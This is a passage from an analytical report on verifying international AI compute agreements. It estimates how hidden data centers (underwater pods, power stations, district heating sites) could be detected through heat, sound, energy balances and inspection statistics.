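Calm water carries away little heat. For a lake or sheltered inlet, Teague and colleagues assumed a drift of only 0.005 meters a second and chose the other values to favor the operator, with 150 MW of heat and a cluster 300 meters wide. The surface would still warm by about 0.7 degrees if the heat mixed through all 35 meters of water, and by 2.4 degrees if it mixed through only 10. They conclude that this effectively rules out calm water. But with chips as efficient as Narvik's, the same computing would warm the water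 by only 0.16 to 0.56 degrees, and a sheltered inlet might be usable.

Measurements from real sites add little. *AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean* (Kshetri, 2026) reports that HiCloud found less than 1 degree of warming near its Hainan pods, but that site is far smaller, and the article does not give the distance or depth of the measurement. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometers from a 5,900 MW nuclear plant in South Korea, but the plant releases its heat at a single point on the surface.

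Teague and colleagues also doubt that SatVu's sharper images would help, because its mid-wave sensor cannot correct for water vapor well enough to measure the sea's absolute temperature. But an analyst looking for a discharge needs only its temperature contrast with the surrounding water, which SatVu's images of Yongbyon showed. The depth of the pods is a bigger obstacle than the choice of sensor.

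### Listening for transformers

Sound travels through water much better than heat does. If an alternating-current cable supplies the pods, their transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the supply frequency. Teague and colleagues used the noise of similar transformers on land to estimate that the whole cluster would produce 127 to 147 decibels on the underwater scale at a distance of 1 meter, compared with about 156 for an offshore wind turbine.

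They assumed that a sensor could detect the hum at about 75 decibels, so the sound could lose 52 to 72 decibels before reaching it. In shallow water, sound loses roughly 15 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance, which gives a range of 3 to 60 kilometers. The seabed absorbs more of the sound over long distances, so they settled on 5 to 20 kilometers. This estimate is still rough, because they put the uncertainty in the source level at 15 decibels either way, which by their own formula changes the range by a factor of ten. A direct-current cable might also avoid the hum, depending on how the pods convert the power.

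At 5 to 20 kilometers, the sensor would have to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. The US Navy's long-range listening network would not help, because it relies on sound traveling through a deep layer of the ocean, and the pods would be in shallow water. A ship or aircraft could drop a floating sensor, but the model the researchers describe lasts only eight hours, and a state hiding a data center would probably be watching for it.

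Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so hearing the hum would not identify its source. A stationary hum at a place with no declared equipment would justify sending an underwater drone to map the seabed with sonar. A drone could cover 9 hectares in a few passes, but its sonar is easy to detect, so an agreement would need to allow these surveys explicitly. Teague and colleagues argue that a state would draw suspicion if it refused them or closed an area of sea to shipping.

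### Repairs, shipyards and cable ships

Maintenance is the main obstacle to training a large model underwater. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour. Technicians on land often fix such faults by hand, by unplugging a network connector or cleaning an optical fiber. On the seabed, the operator has to work around the fault or raise the whole pod.

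Fewer than 1 percent of Natick's 864 servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. That low rate may not apply to AI hardware, since Natick's servers had no AI chips and the sealed nitrogen that probably protected them does not prevent faults in optical connections. Kshetri notes that Microsoft ended the project in 2024 without saying why.

A state could install spare servers instead of making repairs. If each of Meta's interruptions had permanently disabled a different eight-chip server, Meta would have lost about a fifth of its servers in 54 days. The true share must be much lower because restarting fixes many faults. Failed network switches are worse, since each one can cut off many servers. Spares would be expensive for a company, but a government might accept the cost. Teague and colleagues likewise consider the obstacle severe but think a state that puts secrecy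 ahead of cost and speed could overcome it.

Building the site would be harder to hide than running it. Once the pods are 35 meters down, cameras and radar satellites cannot detect them. Before that, a shipyard has to make dozens of pods, barges have to lower them, and a ship has to lay the power cable. Teague and colleagues count about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay heavy power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can detect ships that stop broadcasting. Raising pods for repair would repeatedly bring barges back to the same place.

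The researchers also assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could build the pods, based on the 14 to 17 countries able to build full-sized submarines, and they expect analysts to watch those shipyards. This probably underestimates the number of possible builders. At 35 meters, the pressure on a hull is only about 3.5 atmospheres higher than at the surface, a small fraction of what a submarine withstands, so many makers of tanks and pipelines could build a suitable container. A pod full of liquid at the same pressure as the sea needs even less strength. The cable is a better target for surveillance, but a state could present it as part of an offshore wind farm or lay it before an agreement took effect.

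### Seabed or mountain

Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are a less likely way to evade an agreement than underground ones or data centers inside ordinary industrial buildings. They reason that technicians can reach computers on land, and that deliveries to a factory or mine attract less attention than barges and cable ships. They acknowledge that a finished underwater site might be harder to find.

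Their comparison is qualitative and does not calculate how an underground site would get rid of its heat. Including the heat makes underground sites far from water less attractive than sites like Lefdal, because they need large shafts or surface coolers, while Lefdal uses the sea to remove heat and still lets technicians walk up to the servers. Lefdal already has about 35 times the power of HiCloud's first phase off Shanghai. A state with a steep coast and a suitable mine would therefore gain little by putting its computers on the seabed.

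If underwater data centers become common, factories would produce pods in large numbers and barges would routinely lower them into the sea, so a few dozen undeclared pods would be much harder to notice. Entrepreneur's *While the U.S. Fights Over Where to Put AI Data Centers* reports that China is planning a 500 MW expansion of its wind-powered underwater data center.

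## Checking for cooling disguised as something else

A state without a suitable mine or coastline could put its computers in or beside a building that people already expect to give off heat. Teague and colleagues call this "an even lower barrier" than building underground. Epoch AI, by contrast, argues that large data centers' cooling systems are too big to miss. How easily a site could be hidden this way depends mostly on how much heat its surroundings would give off anyway.

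### Cooling behind walls and roofs

Cooling machines are common on large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Owners often screen rooftop machines for appearance, so a tower or a screen is weak evidence of a concealed data center.

The amount of cooling is better evidence. A large commercial building needs very roughly 100 watts of cooling per square meter on a hot day, or about 2 MW for 18,500 square meters. The example site rejects sixty times as much. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar comparison for a smaller site, where computers equivalent to 10,000 H100s give off about 10 MW and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. A row of cooling towers would look out of place on a building that size. This test works only if the computers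 are in a separate building. In a factory of 100,000 square meters, 10 MW of cooling would be about normal.

Epoch AI's case rests partly on two claims in a footnote: that cooling equipment has to be open to the atmosphere to release hot air or water vapor, and that at AI power densities it has to stand outside the building. Physics requires the opening, but putting the equipment outside is a matter of commercial design, and Amazon's data centers without obvious fans are already an exception.

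Cooling equipment needs the same airflow indoors as outdoors. A factory hall of 50,000 square meters, 10 meters high, that replaces its air five times an hour moves about 700 cubic meters a second. The example site needs ten times that, with openings large enough for the flow. A wall can hide a cooler yard from the road but not from a satellite. A roof close above the fans would trap hot air, which the fans would draw back in. If the liquid enters a dry cooler at 55 degrees Celsius and the outdoor air is at 35, warming the incoming air by 5 degrees reduces the cooler's capacity by a quarter.

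An analyst can use a thermal image of the openings on a cold night to decide whether the building deserves a visit. Electricity records help too, since 120 MW drawn evenly day and night is far more than most factories use. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and continuous industrial processes also draw steady power, so the records only narrow the list of possible sites. An inspector on the site can settle the matter by following the power cables, because a factory that draws 120 MW must have machines that use that much.

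### Computers inside a power station

A thermal power station, which makes electricity with heat from burning fuel or from a nuclear reaction, turns less than half of that heat into electricity. The US Energy Information Administration's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* lists how many British thermal units (Btu) of heat American plants needed at full load in 2024 to make a kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, and the rest of the heat is waste. The gas plant in the table is a combined-cycle plant, which also uses the exhaust of its gas turbine to run a steam turbine.

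| Type of station | Heat used per kWh | Efficiency | Waste heat when producing 1,000 MW | Increase from the example site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10,018 Btu | 34% | 1,940 MW | 6% |
| Nuclear | 10,443 Btu | 33% | 2,060 MW | 6% |
| Gas, combined cycle | 7,548 Btu | 45% | 1,210 MW | 10% |

Almost everything an analyst might look for at a data center is also normal at a power station, including cooling towers, plumes, warm water, transformers and high-voltage lines. Suppose a coal station puts 1,500 MW of waste heat into a river. If the cooling water warms by 10 degrees, the station needs about 36 cubic meters of it a second. Adding the example site's heat to the same flow would warm it by another 0.8 degrees, which ordinary changes in the station's output could easily hide.

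A better check compares the energy entering the station with the energy leaving it:

fuel energy + electricity bought = electricity sold + heat rejected

Apart from small amounts of stored energy, the energy in a power station's fuel leaves as either electricity sold or heat, whether or not there are computers inside. Computers reduce the share sold as electricity. If a coal station that normally sells 1,000 MW gives 120 MW to computers, it sells 880 MW from the same fuel, and its apparent efficiency falls from 34 to 30 percent. Its heat output rises by 6 percent, but its electricity sales fall by 12 percent, and sales meters are usually accurate to well under 1 percent. An estimate of heat from a thermal image can be wrong by a factor of two, so checking whether fuel, electricity and heat match matters more at a power station than any image.

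The operator could burn more coal to keep sales at 1,000 MW, but that would take about 1,270 extra tonnes a day. A station of this size burns roughly one 10,000-tonne trainload a day, so an analyst counting trains would see one extra train about every eight days. If the computers ran on power from the grid instead, the grid's records would show a power station buying 120 MW around the clock.

### What happened to the numbers at Greenidge

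Records from a power plant in Torrey, New York, show the effect. The Greenidge Generating Station is a former coal plant of about 107 MW that now burns mainly natural gas. Its owner tested bitcoin mining there in 2019 and expanded it in 2020. The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Decision of the Regional Director* (2024) reproduces the company's figures for where the electricity went and for its greenhouse gas emissions, which roughly follow the amount of gas burned. The last column shows emissions divided by electricity sold.

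| Period | Sold to the grid | Used by the station | Used for mining | Emissions | Emissions per MWh sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 204,000 MWh | 12,000 MWh | 0 | 196,000 tonnes | 0.96 tonnes |
| 2020 | 216,000 MWh | 32,000 MWh | 132,000 MWh | 375,000 tonnes | 1.74 tonnes |
| January to June 2021 | 76,000 MWh | 16,000 MWh | 112,000 MWh | 195,000 tonnes | 2.56 tonnes |

Greenidge emitted about as much in six months of 2021 as in all of 2018, but sold only slightly more than a third as much electricity. The company told the state that it had not physically changed the equipment that produces the emissions, so a photograph of the boiler house and stack would have shown nothing new. The department's staff concluded from the company's figures that the plant's main purpose had changed. They reached the same conclusion from data the company had reported to federal regulators and from the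 grid operator's records.

Greenidge was an easy case because the owner had disclosed the mining, which by then took 55 percent of the plant's output. At a 1,000 MW station, the example site would take only 12 percent. Greenidge's emissions per megawatt-hour *generated*, counting all three uses, ranged from 0.88 tonnes in 2019 to 0.99 in 2020, also a 12 percent difference. Yearly averages from such a plant therefore could not reveal a load that took 12 percent of its output. A large station that runs steadily should vary less, because it wastes less fuel on starting up and idling.

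Records from other American plants are similarly uneven. Harris and Diehl (2019), in *Withdrawal and Consumption of Water by Thermoelectric Power Plants*, used a heat balance to estimate how much cooling water each plant needed. They treated monthly efficiencies above 44 percent for steam plants and 58 percent for combined-cycle plants as implausible. Of 1,061 nonnuclear plants, 271 had unrealistic efficiencies. Most of these had months in which they burned fuel but delivered no net electricity, often because they were keeping a turbine spinning in reserve. Leaving out the implausible months changed the estimated cooling heat by more than 5 percent at only 28 plants.

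That is encouraging, but the study was looking for impossible values. An efficiency of 30 percent is poor but possible for a coal station, and its owner could blame old equipment or low demand. Water records are even less reliable. *Withdrawal and consumption of water by thermoelectric power plants* (Diehl and Harris, 2014) found that most US thermal generation in 2010 came from plants without physically plausible reports of both water withdrawal and consumption. The more recent *U.S. Operationally Plausible Thermoelectric Water Use Dataset* also excludes implausible values from 2014 to 2024. If fuel and water records disagree, the water records are more likely to be wrong.

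Inspectors could get a much clearer answer by comparing the electricity at the generator with the electricity leaving the site for a few hours at steady output. The difference is the electricity used on site, normally by pumps, fans and other station equipment. At Greenidge, this was about 6 percent of generation before the mining began. At a 1,000 MW station with a similar share, computers using 120 MW would raise it to about 18 percent. The meters would have to stay in place after the test, since the operator could switch the computers off while it was running.

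Meters on the cooling pipes would give a separate check. The IAEA's *Verifying the Research* describes a precedent at research reactors, where a remote monitor uses coolant flow and heat extraction to calculate how much plutonium a reactor has made. The calculation is simpler for computers, because the coolant's flow and temperature rise give the heat directly.

Inspectors can apply the same balance to a factory by counting its products instead of exported electricity. At 13 megawatt-hours per tonne, an aluminum smelter that diverted 120 MW to computers would make about 81,000 tonnes a year less than expected from its electricity use. The check suits factories with a single bulk product. A chemical complex that makes dozens of products has no single ratio of electricity to output, so inspectors would have to meter each of its units separately.

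### Selling the heat to a city

In a district heating network, pipes carry hot water from central plants to homes and offices. The Finnish energy company Fortum is preparing to heat part of the Helsinki region with waste heat from two Microsoft data centers, in Espoo and Kirkkonummi. Fortum (2026) expects this heat to cover about 40 percent of the network's yearly demand of 2 terawatt-hours, and says the network will use about 75 percent of the data centers' waste heat over a year. These figures imply that the data centers will give off about 1.07 terawatt-hours of heat a year, or 122 MW on average, which is almost exactly the heat output of the example site. The true figure is somewhat lower if the 40 percent includes electricity used by the heat pumps, which raise the water to a useful temperature.

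In winter, a site like this could look like an ordinary heating plant. Its heat leaves through buried pipes, so the outdoor coolers may be cold even when the computers are running at full power. The plant's activity is also a poor indicator of computing. Fortum's heat pumps and electric boilers were already running in May 2026, with outdoor air as the heat source, although the data center heat will not arrive until 2027.

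Heat sales explain less in summer, when people need little heat beyond hot water for washing. If July accounts for 3 percent of the year's demand, a reasonable guess for a northern city, the whole Fortum network needs about 81 MW that month. Even if every other heat source shut down, the network could not absorb the example site's 120 MW. Fortum expects to leave a quarter of the data centers' heat unused, an amount equal to their total output over three months. The site therefore needs nearly as much outdoor cooling as a data center that sells no heat, and an analyst should look for it in July.

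Thermal images can also test the claim that a plant takes its heat from the air. An air-source heat pump chills the air passing through it, so its outdoor units should be colder than their surroundings. If the plant supplies plenty of heat while those units are idle and no boiler is running, the heat must come from somewhere else.

The heating company's records should show whether its network has an undeclared heat source, because the company has to measure the heat it sells. If the network delivers 120 MW more than its fuel, electricity and declared heat sources can supply, an undeclared source is providing the difference. Inspectors can find that source by following the incoming warm pipe back to a building.

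### Storing heat only postpones its release

A large tank or cavern could explain why a site looks cold for a while. But one day's heat from the example site would warm about 250,000 cubic meters of water by 10 degrees, so each additional day would require another 250,000 cubic meters or warm the same water by another 10 degrees.

Stores of this size exist. Helen (2020), the Helsinki energy company, describes two rock caverns at Mustikkamaa with an effective volume of 260,000 cubic meters. They can take in heat at 120 MW, the rate at which the example site produces it, and are full after four days. They take longer than a day to fill because their water warms by 40 degrees, from 50 to 90. Computers that return water at 40 to 65 degrees could not heat a store to 90 degrees without heat pumps.

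| Store | Volume | Capacity | Time to fill at 120 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortum's heat pump plants | 20,000 m³ | 800 MWh | 7 hours |
| Helen, Mustikkamaa | 260,000 m³ | 11,500 MWh | 4 days |
| Vantaa, planned | 1,000,000 m³ | 90,000 MWh | 1 month |

The last entry comes from Vantaa Energy's *World's largest cavern thermal energy storage to be built in Vantaa*. A site would need nearly twelve such caverns to store a year's worth of its heat. Helen (2021) describes the bedrock around its own caverns as an excellent insulator, so little of the heat would escape through the rock.

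A heat store makes little difference to a site's average heat release over a period much longer than the store takes to fill. Even if the Mustikkamaa caverns started a 30-day period empty and ended it full, they would absorb only 16 MW on average, so the example site would still have to release 104 MW by other means. An analyst who suspects storage should collect thermal images at different hours over several weeks. The site would also need extra cooling equipment to release the stored heat.

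### Coverings and false heat sources

Researchers have developed surfaces that look colder or warmer to an infrared camera than they are. The 2024 review *Controlling thermal emission with metasurfaces...* explains that these surfaces work by changing emissivity, and that traditional versions work only against a background at a specific temperature. The ground around a cooling yard can change by tens of degrees between afternoon and dawn, so a covering that matched the ground at one time would stand out at the other. Adaptive versions exist, but the review's example is a graphene sheet placed on a researcher's hand, while this report's example site has 10,000 square meters of equipment.

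A covering also doesn't affect the moving air, which carries away nearly all the heat, so a thermometer downwind would give the same reading with or without the covering.

*Radiative metamaterials based on effective-medium theory* (2023), another review, notes that thermal camouflage can produce deceptive signals as well as hide an object. In still air, one or two megawatts would keep 10,000 square meters of metal 10 degrees above its surroundings, so a warm yard is weak evidence of a 120 MW data center unless the site also has the power lines and airflow to match. A decoy could use up inspections, which matters if an agreement allows only a few each year, though it would not hide the real site.

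### What each side of the dispute assumes

Epoch AI disagrees with Teague and colleagues less than the two conclusions suggest, because they consider different kinds of site. Epoch AI writes about gigawatt-scale commercial data centers, whose owners have no reason to hide them and put rows of chillers in the open. It assumes that a site has its own buildings and cooling. Its argument is strong at that scale, because a data center with 1,000 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 would use more electricity than a 1,000 MW power station produces, and would raise the waste heat of a nuclear station that size by 58 percent.

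Teague and colleagues consider 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 MW, and they favor the factory mainly because building and supplying it would attract little attention. They do not estimate how it would reject its heat, so they in effect assume that the host can absorb or explain 150 MW or more. Few ordinary industrial buildings could do either, and governments and analysts already know the locations of most of the power stations, smelters and very large chemical works that could.

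Koopmanschap and Barten take a middle position, judging that a state actively concealing its computers could hide the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They consider the upper end difficult, however, and say that concealment needs more research. The heat figures support the lower end of that range. 10,000 H100-equivalents of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to Anthropic's buildings at Lake Mariner would give off less than 9 MW, which a large factory's existing cooling plant might handle. At that size, an inspector would learn more by checking the factory's electricity meters than by examining its roof.

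## Judging how likely it is that a site was missed

The checks described so far all start from a suspect building, but the parties to an agreement also need to know how likely it is that a country has an undeclared site even though inspectors searched the country and found none. That likelihood depends on how often the search would catch a site of a given size and on how many ordinary buildings resemble one.

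### How cooling blends in as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment on ordinary American buildings with what data centers of three sizes would need. The smallest, at 0.1 MW, fits in a 12-meter container and releases its heat through outdoor units like those of a shop's air conditioner.

| Computing | Heat | Usual cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
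|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling tower arrays or large chiller plants | Towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Small air conditioners with outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioners on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

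A 1 MW site should be much harder to find than a 10 MW one, mainly because many more buildings could plausibly need that much cooling. The percentages above explain only part of the difference, since central chillers are about as rare as cooling towers by number of buildings. At the earlier rough figure of 100 watts per square meter, 10 MW would suit 100,000 square meters of commercial space, and few buildings are that large. One megawatt would suit 10,000 square meters, the size of an ordinary hospital or hotel. A 1 MW site in its own small shed might still look odd to an analyst who examined it closely, but 3 percent of the roughly 6 million commercial buildings in the United States would be 180,000 buildings to examine.

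Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Analysts would also have to rule out other steady users of power, including 137 American cryptocurrency mines that average about 75 MW each and millions of customers that draw a steady 0.1 MW.

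### The test behind the 10 MW line

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW and may fail below that. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on one piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed the only four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

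Four sites are too few to establish a threshold. A program that recognizes half of small data centers would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results fit a limit of 4 MW as well as they fit a limit of 10 MW.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret too, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites were in the sample. If there were ten, the program could be missing as many as 26 percent of large sites and still have a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. With a hundred, the same chance would correspond to a miss rate of 3 percent. They also do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country.

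The test did not cover deliberate concealment, so it is no evidence that satellites would find a 20 MW site under a factory roof. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a state could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, by which they mean that nobody can rule such sites out, not that they are likely. They consider the effects of concealment very uncertain. They also accept that their estimate could be too high, since more effort might reveal smaller sites and intelligence agencies may have methods that open research does not reflect.

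### More computing under the same 10 megawatts

Even if the 10 MW threshold is right, the amount of computing that fits under it keeps growing. At a PUE of 1.2, a site that gives off 10 MW of heat has about 8.3 MW of IT power. The table shows how much computing 8.3 MW supports with different hardware. It also includes Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the most computing of any AI data center in Epoch AI's database, at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power.

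| Hardware | H100-equivalents at a 10 MW site |
|---|---|
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 4,000 |
| Mix at Colossus 2 | 9,800 |
| Google TPU v7, as at Lake Mariner | 11,700 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 16,700 |
| Google's fifth Omaha building, due in 2028 | 42,000 |

If performance per watt kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, 10 MW of power, which supports 10,000 H100-equivalents today, would support about 105,000 in five years. That is slightly more than the 100,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten now consider difficult to hide. They also expect better algorithms to reduce the computing that a dangerous system needs, so inspectors would have to find clusters that do less computing and give off less heat for the same amount of it.

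This is why they expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before other parts of an agreement do. When the permitted amount of computing falls, inspectors can still track new chips from the factory or monitor chips in declared data centers, although at greater expense. Inspectors searching for unknown sites, however, have less heat to detect and more buildings to check.

### What Epoch AI's 46 percent measures

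Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. This figure is a share of capacity, not the chance of finding a hidden site, and the other 54 percent is not necessarily hidden.

The figure compares the capacity of the sites in the database with a total based on chip sales. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and omits most that opened before 2024. It finds them mainly through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and sometimes by luck. While looking for one of Meta's data centers in the New Albany Business Park in Ohio, the team noticed others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Much of the missing capacity is probably in ordinary data centers the team has not yet cataloged. Epoch AI says that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant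 amount of computing.

Using earlier Epoch AI data, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that cataloged sites held only 15 percent of the world's AI chips. The share has risen since then because the catalog has grown, which does not mean that deliberately hidden sites have become easier to find. Even if the catalog covered 99 percent of the 20.2 million chips in those data, the remaining 200,000 or so would be enough for a large hidden site. Epoch AI's current interval is 49 percentage points wide, so nobody could detect a missing 1 percent by subtracting the capacity in known sites from the total sold.

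Sales records can set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of those 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but around a million of the rest, and they treat that remainder as an approximate bound on the largest hidden cluster.

Evidence about cooling can lower that bound. A million H100s would need about 1,300 MW of IT power, more than the 1,037 MW at New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest AI data center by power in Epoch AI's database. A state could hardly hide that much cooling in one place, although it could split the chips among many sites. The bound has a weakness, however. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, so a state could hide chips that one of its own companies had bought openly.

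### One hidden site among 20,000 buildings

Suppose a country has 20,000 buildings large enough to hold a data center, and exactly one contains an undeclared site. Analysts run a program over photographs of all 20,000. It flags 95 percent of data centers and wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings. These numbers are invented, and the program would probably do worse on a site that a state has disguised.

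The program will probably flag the hidden site, but it will also flag about 200 innocent buildings. The chance that any particular flagged building is the site is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 200) = 0.5 percent

Ordinary buildings outnumber the site so heavily that more than 99 percent of flags are wrong, even though the program seems accurate.

Analysts can narrow the list with a separate check, such as a thermal image taken on a cold night. Suppose this check flags 90 percent of working data centers and 2 percent of other buildings. If its errors are independent of the program's, only about four of the 200 innocent buildings will remain. A convenient way to combine the results is

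odds after a check = odds before × share of data centers flagged ÷ share of other buildings flagged

For any one building, the odds start at 1 to 19,999. A flag from the photographs multiplies them by 95, and a flag from the thermal image by 45. Together, the two flags bring the odds to about 1 to 4.7, or 18 percent.

The shorter list matters because agreements may allow very few inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. At seven a year, inspectors would need almost 29 years to visit 201 buildings, but less than a year to visit five.

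Requiring both flags makes inspectors more likely to miss the hidden site, which will trigger both only 85.5 percent of the time. If they instead visited every building that either check flagged, they would reach the site 99.5 percent of the time but would also have to visit about 600 other buildings.

In practice, nobody knows beforehand whether a hidden site exists. Suppose the other parties think there is a 20 percent chance of one, and inspectors visit every building on their list without finding one. If the search would have caught a hidden site 95 percent of the time, the chance that one exists falls to 1.2 percent. If it would have caught one only half the time, the chance falls to 11 percent, and if only a tenth of the time, to 18 percent. An unsuccessful search is therefore reassuring only if it would probably have caught a disguised site, and Clymer's test did not measure how likely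 that is.

### When both checks fail for the same reason

The calculation for two checks assumed that a building's two results were independent, which is often false for cooling. The photograph program would tend to flag buildings with unusually large cooling yards, such as bitcoin mines and refrigerated warehouses, and many of these stay warm all night. If 60 of the 200 flagged buildings were warm, instead of four, each warm building would have only a 1.4 percent chance of being the site.

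Both checks can also miss the same site. If their errors were independent, both would miss the hidden site 0.5 percent of the time. But a site that sends its heat into a fjord, as the Lefdal mine in Norway does, has no fans to photograph and no warm coolers on the surface. If the thermal image missed every site that the photographs missed, the chance of missing the hidden site would be 5 percent, ten times as high. It could be much higher in practice, because a state that knew which checks to expect could choose a design that defeated both.

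Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with electricity records. They describe the two as independent because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. This works for a site in a warehouse but fails for one inside a power station, which can hide both the heat and the power use.

Evidence from people should depend less on how a site is cooled, because an engineer can report a site even if its heat goes into the sea. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These could also fail together, since a state could weaken both whistleblowing and interviews by choosing a small, loyal workforce. But that choice would not reduce the site's heat, so a human source and a thermal image are less likely to fail together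 than two kinds of image.

### How much computing a state might divert

The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, has tried to estimate how much computing a state could keep out of an agreement. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China move nearly all AI chips to data centers that both can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, says in the blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99 percent of the relevant computing is in large data centers that states could declare.

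The group estimates, with an 80 percent interval, that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This estimate comes from a passage that a reader quotes under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*. Alexander's remaining 1.5 percent is close to the pessimistic end of that range. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

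These figures estimate how much computing a state might divert, not the chance that the diverted computing would stay hidden. The reader puts the median estimate at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which, according to a reply, is before accounting for detection. With NVIDIA's Vera Rubin servers, that much computing would give off about 900 MW of heat. With chips as efficient as those Epoch AI expects in Google's fifth Omaha building, it would give off about 360 MW, three times as much as the example site.

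The state could divide this among 36 to 90 sites of 10 MW each. If each site had a 95 percent chance of going unnoticed, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be 16 percent for 36 sites and 1 percent for 90. Dividing the project makes each site harder to find but gives analysts many more chances to find one. Those extra chances largely disappear if all the sites use the same disguise and analysts cannot recognize it.

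The chance of missing a site also falls with each year of searching. Alexander reports the group's calculation that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If analysts had an independent 10 percent chance of finding it each year, it would have a 35 percent chance of going undetected for ten years. At 20 percent a year, that chance would fall to 11 percent. But the yearly chances may not be independent, because a disguise that worked in one year might well work in the next. Faster progress in algorithms could also shorten the decade.

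### How much doubt a government will accept

No calculation can determine what chance of missing a site is acceptable. During the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley argues that the demands for three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

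Daley expects AI agreements to face the same difficulty, because any access that reassures one side may also expose the other's secrets. Two hundred visits to factories that aren't hiding data centers would give inspectors much information unrelated to AI, so a state could have legitimate reasons to refuse the visits.

The amount of doubt a government can tolerate also depends on what a hidden site could do. A government worried only about clusters of a million H100-equivalents could rely heavily on satellites and a few inspections a year. But within about five years, a cluster of 10,000 may need no more cooling than a hospital, so a government worried about clusters that small would need to know where the chips are.
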